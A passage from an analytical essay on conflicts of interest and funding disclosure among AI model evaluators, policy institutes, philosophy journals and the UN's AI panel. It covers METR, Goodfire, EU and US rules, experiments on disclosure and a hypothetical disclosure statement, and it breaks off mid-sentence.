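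Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, develops tools for studying what happens inside AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 as part of a $50 million funding round led by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that is also a major investor in Anthropic.

AEF-1 allows this because requirement 2.2 is about control by the company under assessment, here OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under requirement 2.4, but Bak-Coleman points out that nothing in the standard expressly bars a competitor from controlling an evaluator. He also acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A minority investor in a round of that size may have very little. The September letter might not forbid the arrangement either, because people don't usually say that an investor with a few per cent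 of a company owns it.

Anthropic would benefit if Goodfire's findings made OpenAI look careless, so a reader of a harsh report would want to know about Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. But Goodfire may well have a stronger interest in pleasing OpenAI. According to thezvi, Goodfire's researchers will use its own platform to analyse OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. A successful project would be excellent advertising for the platform, and OpenAI could become an important customer. If Goodfire does have more to gain from pleasing OpenAI than from pleasing Anthropic, AEF-1's question about competitors' shares would draw readers' attention to the weaker interest.

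There is also a risk that confidential information about OpenAI's training could reach a rival. OpenAI is able to look after itself here, because it chose Goodfire and can limit in the contract what Goodfire shares with investors. Readers have no such protection against bias. They would need to know:

- how large Anthropic's stake is now
- whether it comes with a board seat or a right to see company information
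- whether OpenAI pays Goodfire, or has agreed to consider buying its platform afterwards

American panels that write guidelines on heart disease let a member with a relevant tie to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects, as Bak-Coleman explains. Similarly, Goodfire could carry out the technical analysis while an assessor with no connection to Anthropic or OpenAI's business checked the conclusions.

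### How METR applies its test

METR's main test is whether a tie would weaken a reasonable outsider's trust in the assessment, so it can cover a sister's shares, a job offer or a close friendship without a separate rule for each. It would also let METR ignore trivial ties that a strict checklist would include.

The test's reliability depends on the judgement of the people who apply it. METR's staff may think it normal to have friends at the company they are assessing, but a member of the public might not. They also know their colleagues are honest, which a reasonable outsider doesn't know. METR could reduce this problem by asking someone from outside the field to judge a sample of past cases and comparing the results with its own decisions.

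METR promised to report any conflict it hasn't mitigated, and the disclosure of the job talks at Anthropic fits that promise. But METR could perhaps have mitigated this conflict, since one researcher can usually be assigned to a different project. Briefly explaining what work the researcher did, and who checked it, would let readers judge whether the remaining conflict mattered.

METR's reports also describe the terms on which it worked, which can matter more than anyone's personal ties. For example, the appendix to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR wrote that in future it wanted such reviews to allow only redactions.

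The veto was less dangerous because Anthropic let METR tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people could have asked why if it had never appeared. According to the appendix, Anthropic saw METR's list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two versions of the review on 27 April. Anthropic therefore knew what the criticism would be a month before it received the final versions.

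One of METR's criticisms concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which was the company's main evidence that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them at first gave answers suggesting it might be able to within three months. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question and objected that Anthropic's statement was inaccurate. It expected Anthropic to correct this, so it removed the point from its updated review but explained the change in the appendix. Readers can therefore see how Anthropic's early look at the draft changed the review, which a conflict-of-interest statement alone would not have shown.

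### European law

Evaluators can ignore AEF-1 without legal consequences. European law is more demanding but leaves much unspecified. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. The two main exceptions are for models that are similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, and for developers that look for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

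To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, good information security, and a willingness to protect confidential information. The code describes independence only in general terms, with no maximum share of revenue and no waiting period for former employees. The developer also chooses the evaluator, so it can pick the most lenient of those who qualify.

The EU is stricter about audits of very large online platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It also can't audit the same platform for more than 10 years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules would answer part of Bak-Coleman's criticism, because they cover recent as well as current business.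 But they apply to the audit firm's services, not to its team members' earlier jobs, and the platform still pays for the audit.

The strictest European rule applies when the European Commission evaluates a model itself. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts for this, and they must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. An expert with close ties to Anthropic would therefore be a poor choice to evaluate an OpenAI model, even with no connection to OpenAI. Because the Commission appoints the experts, the developer can't choose a more sympathetic one.

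In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, commented on a draft EU text about how these evaluations would work. The draft would let the Commission demand access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that runs it, and everything the developer's own employees can use. The institute welcomed this because it would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access. Unlike AEF-1 or the September letter, a legal right of access would also free evaluators from worrying about whether the company will invite them back.

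This route also creates conflicts of interest. The European AI Office, which enforces the rules, pays METR for technical help under a contract. This financial tie seems fairly harmless, because the AI Office gains nothing from a false result about a particular company. But a regulator may want evidence that its own rules are working, so evaluators should also disclose when a regulator is a client.

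### American proposals

Developers in the United States mostly decide for themselves how independent their evaluators must be. The companies that signed the White House document in September promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but evaluators still have no uniform rules, as NPR reported. A company could hire an evaluator it partly owned and argue that it had kept its promise.

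California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to report third parties' role in their risk assessments, so readers can learn whether there was an outside evaluation, but not who paid for it or whether the evaluator's staff owned shares in the company. An earlier version of the bill would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, was an early attempt to give private verification bodies an official role. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve organisations that certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general would have had to consider an applicant's independence from the AI industry, and could have withdrawn approval if a change in the organisation compromised that independence.

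Judging a verifier's independence from the whole industry avoids the problem of competitors' stakes. Under this kind of scheme, however, several approved bodies might compete to provide certification, which is valuable to developers. A body known to be strict could lose customers to a more lenient one, even if it got only a small share of its revenue from any single developer. Credit rating agencies faced this problem because issuers could shop around for the best rating. A state agency that assigned each developer to a verifier would remove the incentive to be lenient, much as a pooled fund would.

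The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, took an approach close to AEF-1's. It would have required NIST, the government's standards institute, to write voluntary guidelines for outside assessments of AI. To count as unaffiliated, an assessor could not share an owner or an employee with the developer and had to show that it was financially independent. The bill didn't define financial independence as a percentage. Like requirement 2.2, it covered ties to the developer under assessment and not to its competitors, so Goodfire's tie to Anthropic would probably not have stopped Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

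### Independence and strength of evidence

Much of the official work on evaluators is about how to measure AI systems, not who funds the evaluators. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union are among the ten members of a group that used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says it has refocused on the science behind evaluations. The guidance is meant to help third-party evaluators work in comparable ways, which also makes it easier to notice when one is unusually lenient.

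The proposal for frontier AI auditing published in January 2026 addresses both the independence of auditors and the strength of their evidence. Outside auditors would verify developers' safety claims using deep access to non-public information, and each audit would have a level from AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit would cover a system over a limited period. At AAL-4, auditors would check continuously, using methods that could withstand an attempt to deceive them.

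AEF-1's disclosures can't replace such a scale. An evaluator with no ties to a developer could pass every question about money and still produce a favourable report that shows very little, because it spent only two days with a public model. METR had far better access for its November assessment of Anthropic, but readers could check far less of its evidence. A report that gives both the evaluator's ties and its level of access lets readers judge whether bias or weak evidence is the bigger concern.

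Boiler inspection is a hopeful precedent for combining the two. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the model of TÜV, the German inspection bodies that grew out of efforts to stop steam boilers from exploding. Boiler owners founded and paid for the first of these bodies in the 1860s, so the inspectors depended on the people they inspected. But each body had many members, and an owner couldn't easily hide an explosion. AI evaluators have only a handful of companies to inspect, and the public may never learn that an evaluation missed something, so evaluators have a greater need than boiler inspectors did for rules that someone else can enforce.

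## Disclosure in universities, journals and policy institutes

AEF-1 and the proposed laws apply to people who test AI systems, but much of what lawmakers read about AI comes from professors and policy institutes, who mostly follow the rules of universities, journals and the American tax code. Revenue share is an even weaker guide to independence for them than for testers, because a gift that is tiny for a university can be the whole budget of one research centre.

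### One gift, several percentages

In January 2019 Facebook, now Meta, announced that it would give the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years, an average of $1.5 million a year, to start an institute for ethics in AI. The gift's share of revenue depends on whose revenue it is measured against. The first two rows below describe the actual gift, and the others are illustrations.

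| Whose income | Income per year | Facebook's share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole university | More than €1 billion | About 0.1% |
| The institute at its start, with Facebook as the only outside donor | $1.5m | 100% |
| The institute, if it raised as much again elsewhere | $3m | 50% |
| A researcher hired with the gift | One salary | 100% |
| A professor at the institute on the university's payroll | One salary | 0% |

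A funder's share is best measured against the budget of the smallest group that would have to change its plans if the money stopped, which here is the institute. The university could accurately have said that Facebook supplied a thousandth of its income, but that would have been a poor measure of Facebook's influence, because the income also supports physicists and surgeons who would not write about Facebook anyway.

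The last row can mislead too. A professor who runs such an institute may get no pay from the company but could lose their staff and research programme if the gift ended. Facebook and the university both described the institute as independent. To judge that, a reader would need to see the gift agreement, especially whether it let the company cancel later payments or gave it any say over who ran the institute.

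Endowed chairs are even harder to express as a percentage. If a company gives $5 million and the university spends 4% of it each year, the chair receives $200,000 a year indefinitely. The company's share of the university's revenue is zero in every year after the gift, though its money may still pay the professor's entire salary. The company can't take the money back, so the professor has little to fear from it. The company has most of its influence at the start, when it agrees on the chair's subject.

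### What authors must report

Journals and conferences avoid the problem of the university's size by asking authors about their own ties. Medicine has the most detailed system. Many medical journals use a 13-item form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. The first item covers all support for the paper since the authors began planning the work, including money, materials and help with writing. The other 12 cover the past 36 months and include grants, consulting fees, payment for lectures, travel, patents, seats on boards, shares, and gifts of equipment or services.

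On the form, authors list their ties to any company or nonprofit whose interests the paper might affect. An author writing about an Anthropic model would therefore list consulting for OpenAI, though many other rules don't cover ties to competitors. Free tokens would go under gifts and services. Authors don't have to give amounts, so a $500 lecture fee and a $500,000 consulting contract can look much the same.

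The form has no separate line for past employment, a gap that matters more for AI than for medicine. An author who left a developer last year would have to mention that job under the final item, for "other" interests. An author who left four years ago but kept shares in the company would still have to list them.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required authors to disclose funding since 2020. The published paper must name the financial support for the work and any related financial interests outside it. Authors write the disclosure in their own words, without a list of questions to prompt them. The rule covers only financial ties, so an unpaid advisory role at a developer or early access to an unreleased model could go unmentioned.

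NeurIPS reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, so authors leave the funding section out of the version they submit. Anonymity protects unknown authors from prejudice, but it also means that reviewers can't look harder at a paper whose sponsor would benefit from its results. Authors do tell the conference about their recent employers and collaborators. The organisers use these details to avoid assigning papers to the authors' colleagues, but the published paper doesn't have to include them.

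Philosophy has much weaker disclosure norms. Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, philosophers of science at two University of California campuses, call them "basically non-existent" in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026). They think this is largely because private money used to be rare in their field. Technology companies now support work on AI ethics through labs, centres, fellowships and consulting. O'Connor told the journal *Science* that there had been "much, much more connection" between industry and philosophy in the past five years (quoted in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026).

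### The philosophers' open letter

In July 2026 O'Connor and Callender published an open letter asking all philosophy journals to require disclosure from authors. It had about 170 signatures when they wrote about it that month. The proposal covers any potential conflict that "would reasonably appear to relate" to the research, according to the extract in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026). The letter gives two sets of examples:

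- financial ties, such as a job, consulting, grants, or shares in a relevant company
- non-financial ties, such as past affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees

This list is broader than the NeurIPS rule and explicitly mentions access to models and past affiliations, the two ties the other systems are most likely to miss. Unlike the medical form, it has no time limit.

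It is less obvious that philosophers need such a rule. Readers can see the whole of a philosophical argument, unlike the many hidden choices in a drug trial, and a grant from Anthropic can't make a valid argument invalid. The philosopher Victor Kumar considers this objection in Open Questions' *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* and finds it unconvincing. An author with industry ties may ignore an awkward question, give a weak objection far more space than a strong one, or draw too bold a conclusion. A company can also fund only philosophers who already hold convenient views, making their work more visible than their opponents'.

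Kumar, who is enthusiastic about AI and has taken no money from the industry, supports the basic demand for disclosure but thinks parts of the letter go too far. He objects to asking about close personal relationships and to asking authors to add disclosures to published papers, since no such rule existed when they submitted them. He also thinks that a failure to disclose may call for a correction rather than a retraction.

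These criticisms seem mostly right. A journal could limit the personal question to relatives and household members, whom an author can identify without deciding which friends are close. Retraction makes sense when a hidden tie means readers can no longer trust the data, but many philosophy papers have no data. The case for adding disclosures to old papers is stronger, because people still cite them. Journals would do better, though, to invite such notes than to punish authors who don't provide them.

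Patrick Lin, a philosopher with industry ties who signed the letter, worried about the paperwork. He commented on O'Connor and Callender's post that he probably couldn't work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over 20 years. O'Connor replied that typical disclosure policies clearly cover travel gifts, and Callender recalled that drug companies used to send doctors on free trips to the Bahamas and Paris. Lin pointed out that neither *Science* nor *Nature* mentions travel in its policy. The medical form does, but it covers only the past three years, so authors would have far fewer trips to trace. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested that each author keep a public register of interests and link to it from new papers. Readers of old papers could then also see ties the author has formed since.

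Even very small gifts may matter. Ciurria (2025) argues that corporate donations bias philosophers in the same way that free meals bias doctors towards prescribing the sponsor's drugs. This is plausible, but it is much harder to show that a gift made a philosopher more favourable to free markets than to compare doctors' prescriptions with the meals they received.

Kumar's larger complaint is that the letter overlooks pressure in the opposite direction. He writes that most work in AI ethics is critical of AI and that careers, journals and grants reward finding problems with it. He adds that the Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities, has put social justice first in all its grantmaking since 2020. Callender answered that a small amount of biased research can still have a large effect, as a handful of scientists did on the debate over climate change. Neither counted papers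 or compared findings by funder. Their disagreement hardly affects the case for disclosure, which would apply to a Mellon grant as well as to one from Google. Kumar's essay ends by disclosing a grant from the PPE Research Consortium and the John Templeton Foundation.

Kumar worries most about what might come next. He argues that if AI companies really resemble tobacco companies, disclosure is far too weak a remedy, and some signatories may want journals to ban submissions from philosophers with AI industry funding. Callender says the letter is about "transparency, not disassociation", though he thinks cutting ties is justified in special cases such as tobacco. He also describes a middle option at the University of California, where researchers may accept tobacco money but doing so triggers a special review.

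In an early response to the letter, a commenter writing for *The Journal of Philosophy* said the journal's editors would consider the proposal before they reopened submissions.

### General support and earmarked grants

Policy institutes depend on donors much as university centres do, but they usually publish their own reports, so no journal asks about their funding. Readers judging a report first need to know whether a donor gave *general support*, which the institute can spend on anything within its mission, or an *earmarked* grant for a particular purpose.

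Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies, academics and campaigners together, attached a statement titled *Funding Disclosure* to one of its studies. The statement says that the nonprofit itself paid for the study, and that the general support it gets from companies is legally classified as charitable contributions that buy nothing in return. It names Apple as a contributor and adds that an Apple employee was on the board when the study first came out.

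Apple gave general support, so it couldn't direct its gift to a study that suited it. Mentioning the board seat is still useful, because a board member normally has a say in the organisation's strategy and in who runs it. The statement doesn't include the gift's size, so readers can't tell from it how much the organisation would lose if Apple left.

An earmarked grant gives the donor more say over the subject but usually puts less of the institute at risk. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on children and AI. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the money will help develop tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children. These tools could well produce results that embarrass OpenAI, but the company chose to fund measurement instead of, say, research on whether young children should use chatbots at all. Someone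 judging the work would want to know who picks the researchers and whether OpenAI sees the results early.

Earmarks also restrict spending less than they appear to, because money for one purpose frees up money for another. Suppose an institute with $2 million of general support plans to spend $500,000 on a study of chip exports. If a donor then gives $500,000 earmarked for that study, the institute can spend its own $500,000 on something else. The grant nominally pays for the export study, but in effect it makes the other project possible.

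The same is true of Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, the campaign group discussed earlier. Anthropic's condition bars the group from using the money to influence federal elections, but the gift could still pay for staff, polling and educational events, which would leave more of the other donors' money for elections.

### What American law lets donors hide

Donors to American nonprofits can often stay anonymous, depending on the organisation's legal form. Most research institutes are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Groups that mainly campaign on issues often use section 501(c)(4), which allows more political activity but doesn't make gifts tax-deductible. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising but must name their donors.

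| Legal form | Example | Who learns the names of large donors |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Good Ventures | The tax authority and the public |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | METR | The tax authority only |
| 501(c)(4) group | Public First Action, Build American AI | Neither |
| Super PAC | Leading the Future | The election regulator and the public |

Charities and 501(c)(4) groups generally report the size of each large gift on a schedule to their annual return, but the public copy can show the amounts without the donors' names. A reader may therefore be able to calculate that one donor supplied 60% of a policy institute's revenue without learning whether that donor was an AI developer, a foundation or a private individual. Without that information, the reader cannot tell what the share means.

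Readers can sometimes identify a donor from foundations' own tax returns, which list their grants. This doesn't work for gifts made directly by individuals or companies, which have no such public return. Returns are also filed late. With the usual extension, a nonprofit can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, long after a bill it lobbied for has passed or failed.

Donors' names can go undisclosed when money passes from one legal form to another, as happened with Public First Action. The group funds a nonpartisan, a Democratic and a Republican super PAC. Six people gave to these PACs directly, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. The donors of at least $5.5 million that reached the PACs through Public First Action remain anonymous. Transformer found this ironic because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its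 top policy issue. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 directly to a PAC, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

If the group has received the full $20 million from Anthropic and at least $5.5 million from others, Anthropic supplied at most 78% of its donations. The share could be much lower, depending on how much the unnamed donors gave.

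Leading the Future, which opposes what it regards as undue restrictions on AI, is more open about its main donors, whose names are public because it is a super PAC. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) lists $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, and a combined $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. But Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that can take money from other donors without naming them.

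Build American AI's executive director and OpenAI have given conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI funds the group. The director, Nathan Leamer, wrote to a reporter in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say" but deal with the two men who run Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the messages alongside two denials. Leading the Future's spokesperson said that neither it nor any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

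Leamer may have counted the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future as OpenAI's money. That would reconcile his first message with the denials, since OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and their money could have reached Build American AI through the super PAC. It wouldn't fully explain his remark about corporate funders having a say. Leamer was well placed to know who paid for his work, but he had no obvious reason to word a text message carefully. A public list of Build American AI's donors would probably settle the question, but the law doesn't require one.

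These gaps also affect estimates of the AI industry's political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and leading figures at more than $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections. The centre, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, counted gifts to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors, but could not count gifts that have stayed secret.

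### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

An early dispute over who funds AI policy advice concerned Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work as fellows in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. According to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Politico described Horizon as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy.

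Critics told Politico that Horizon's fellows were steering lawmakers towards distant catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared this would lead to licensing rules that favoured leading companies, including Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had personal and financial ties. Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected this account, saying that Horizon was independent and that its fellows didn't follow a funder's policy agenda.

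Both accounts could be partly right. A funder that selects people who already share its concerns needn't instruct them. But congressional offices have few technical staff, and they accept fellows because they want the help. Settling the matter would require comparing what these offices did on AI with what similar offices did without a fellow.

Revenue share does not capture this funding because Horizon pays the fellow directly, so the money never appears in the congressional office's budget. Yet an outside donor may be covering the whole salary of the office's main adviser on AI. The office could tell anyone who meets with the fellow who funds the position.

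Two months later Politico reported that RAND, a large policy research organisation, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. In its defence, RAND said it exists to give policymakers this kind of advice, and pointed to its safeguards for research quality. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, so the grants were only about 4% of its income, and a disclosure threshold of 5% of total revenue would not have required RAND to disclose them. Yet they were surely a much larger share of what it spent on AI and biological risks, the subjects they funded.

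The people who publicised such ties had interests too. According to Semafor, allies of those who want faster AI development encouraged the media to cover the influence of AI sceptics and effective altruists on Biden's administration. This may help explain why the network got so much attention, though it doesn't make Politico's facts wrong.

### The UN's scientific panel

A similar dispute reached the United Nations in 2026. Its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all governments a shared account of the evidence. On 25 September, Byline Times (2026) reported that the panel had ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the news site exposed them.

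The UN had presented the panel as free of such problems. When Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the members, he called it the first "fully independent" global scientific body of its kind and said they would serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution, according to a UN transcript. When a journalist asked how an organisation short of cash would pay for the panel, Guterres replied that there would be many possibilities for finding the money.

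Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their employers, but they still have ties to them. The members include a research leader at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. Even if both are fair-minded, each has financial ties to a company whose products the panel may discuss.

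By July the UN Scientific Panel on AI had named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel had not given the amounts or conditions of this funding, separated cash from in-kind support, or published declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They also disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

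Even full accounts would cover only money paid to the panel itself. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists one of the panel's two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. LawZero's early donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic. Bengio has often criticised the leading AI companies, so it would be a mistake to infer his views from these gifts. But a member's declaration should include such ties, because a list of the panel's donors would not show them.

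The founding document of the UN's AI panel did not set out how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended limiting industry ties from the start. A central committee of experts would have had no direct ties to industry or government, with support from working groups of 15 to 20 people. Up to three members of each group, or 15% to 20%, could have had industry ties. A cap on people shares some weaknesses with a cap on revenue, since three members who draft the key chapter could have more influence than the other 17. It also depends on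 what counts as a tie, because a professor whose centre is funded by a developer's gift might be classed as an academic without industry ties.

Other scientific bodies rely more on declarations of interest, and Tucker and colleagues compare three models. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open model for the UN's AI panel, and a committee that can recuse members. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output.

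If the panel published the forms, readers could use them to judge a chapter on, say, the safety of Google's models, but they couldn't stop a Google employee from drafting it. A committee that reviewed the forms could prevent that, but unless the forms were public, outsiders would have to trust its decisions. The panel could adopt both measures before its next report without replacing any members or finding new donors.

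## Writing a disclosure and checking someone else's

Even if every member of the UN panel published a full declaration, readers would still have to decide how much less to trust a chapter because of it. Experiments suggest people are bad at this. Disclosing a conflict can also make the person who discloses it more biased.

### Experiments on disclosure

In the coin-jar experiment mentioned earlier, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) divided 147 students into estimators and advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while the others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Where advisers were paid for high guesses, half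 of the estimators saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the advice.

The six jars held $18.16 on average. The other averages in this table come from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
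| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their advice by another $4. The gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, and the guesses became less accurate. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

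The jars were a poor test in one respect, because students tended to guess too low and inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but the harm came from guesses that were much too high or much too low.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using house prices. It also paired each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds and had advisers write the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 when they kept it secret and $255,394 when they disclosed it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied two possible reasons for the higher figure: advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and they feel less guilty once they have given a warning.

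Other experiments disagree about whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable results often come from experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the argument is reasonable because few evaluators lie outright and bias is usually harder to spot. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

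Doctors may react too strongly, or at least too uniformly, to a funding statement. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) invited 503 specialists in internal medicine to judge summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The summaries differed in the rigour of the trial and in whether they listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or left it out. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with NIH funding.

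The doctors marked down company-funded trials even when they were large and well designed. The researchers found this worrying and argued that rigour should matter more than the funding disclosure, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2012). *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's blog, took the other side, judging by its title. The Cochrane review gives the sceptics some support, because standard checks of methods didn't explain why sponsored trials had better results.

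The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Later studies found less of an effect. A 2014 trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that funding or conflict-of-interest statements had a large impact on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. In a 2019 study of Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, disclosing company funding had no detectable effect on how reliable or relevant they thought a trial was, but they were more critical of trials with positive results.

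*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of real review decisions at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose reviewers don't normally see authors' disclosures. For each of the 888 papers analysed, at least one reviewer received the disclosures in a separate email and at least one did not. Informed reviewers gave the papers an average of 2.74 out of 5, and the others gave 2.70. When authors had reported a conflict, informed reviewers gave an average of 2.96 and the others 2.85, so the informed reviewers were slightly more generous, if anything. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points, which the journal's editors had considered the smallest that would change a decision.

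Most of the informed reviewers remembered the disclosure, and reviewers generally believed they could correct for a conflict they knew about. But nobody had told them how, and John and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on whether a reviewer should recommend rejection, look harder at the methods or consult another expert. Many of the disclosed ties were also grants from governments or nonprofits, which reviewers might sensibly have ignored. Only 115 papers had company funding. The scores that informed and uninformed reviewers gave those papers barely differed either, but the trial wasn't designed to compare types of funder.

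These experiments suggest that an organisation can't rely on readers alone to correct for a conflict of interest, though none of them involved AI evaluations and they don't show which wording works best. An organisation that discloses a conflict should also describe what it did about it. Medical guidelines already ask for this. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that reports of trials include any steps to limit the influence of authors' interests. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, which covers reviews of research, gives the example of keeping reviewers from assessing studies they wrote.

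The coin-jar results suggest that authors who have disclosed a tie may become less careful, which is a reason to have someone else check their findings. The Annals trial supports putting the disclosure beside the conclusion it affects, because a separate message had no effect. But position alone may not be enough. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low before estimating quantities such as the US population. The suggestion influenced them even when they had just read that its source wanted a high answer. A second opinion from someone without the conflict would probably help readers more than a bolder warning.

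### A statement for the invented evaluator

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator is about to publish a report on developer A's new model. The revenue figures below come from the earlier calculation, and the contract terms and staff ties are newly made up for this example.

> *Funding and interests, 1 December 2026.* A, which built this model, did not pay us to test it. But in 2025, 65% of our $10 million revenue came from sources with a financial interest in A. A foundation that owns shares in A gave 40%, and twenty-five people who worked for A when they gave contributed $100,000 each, or 25% in total. B, a competitor of A, paid us 10% for a separate study, and governments provided the other 25%. None of these percentages has changed by more than five points so far in 2026. A also gave us free model use in 2025, worth $1.5 million at list price. If we count it as revenue, the share connected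 to A is 70%. We used another $300,000 worth for this report. The foundation told us that shares in A make up about a tenth of its endowment, and that it owns none in B. We don't know how many shares A's employees own. A could correct factual errors in this report and remove trade secrets, but could not change our conclusions, or delay or block publication. It removed two passages, one of which supported our third finding. A can end our access to its unreleased models at 30 days' notice. B did not see this report before publication. One of the six authors worked for A until 2024 and owns no shares in it. Our research director took no part in this report because her husband works for A. No author has discussed a job with A or B since the work began. Because more than 15% of our revenue came from sources with an interest in A, we asked a reviewer with no ties to any developer to check our findings.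 She saw all our evidence, including the passages that A 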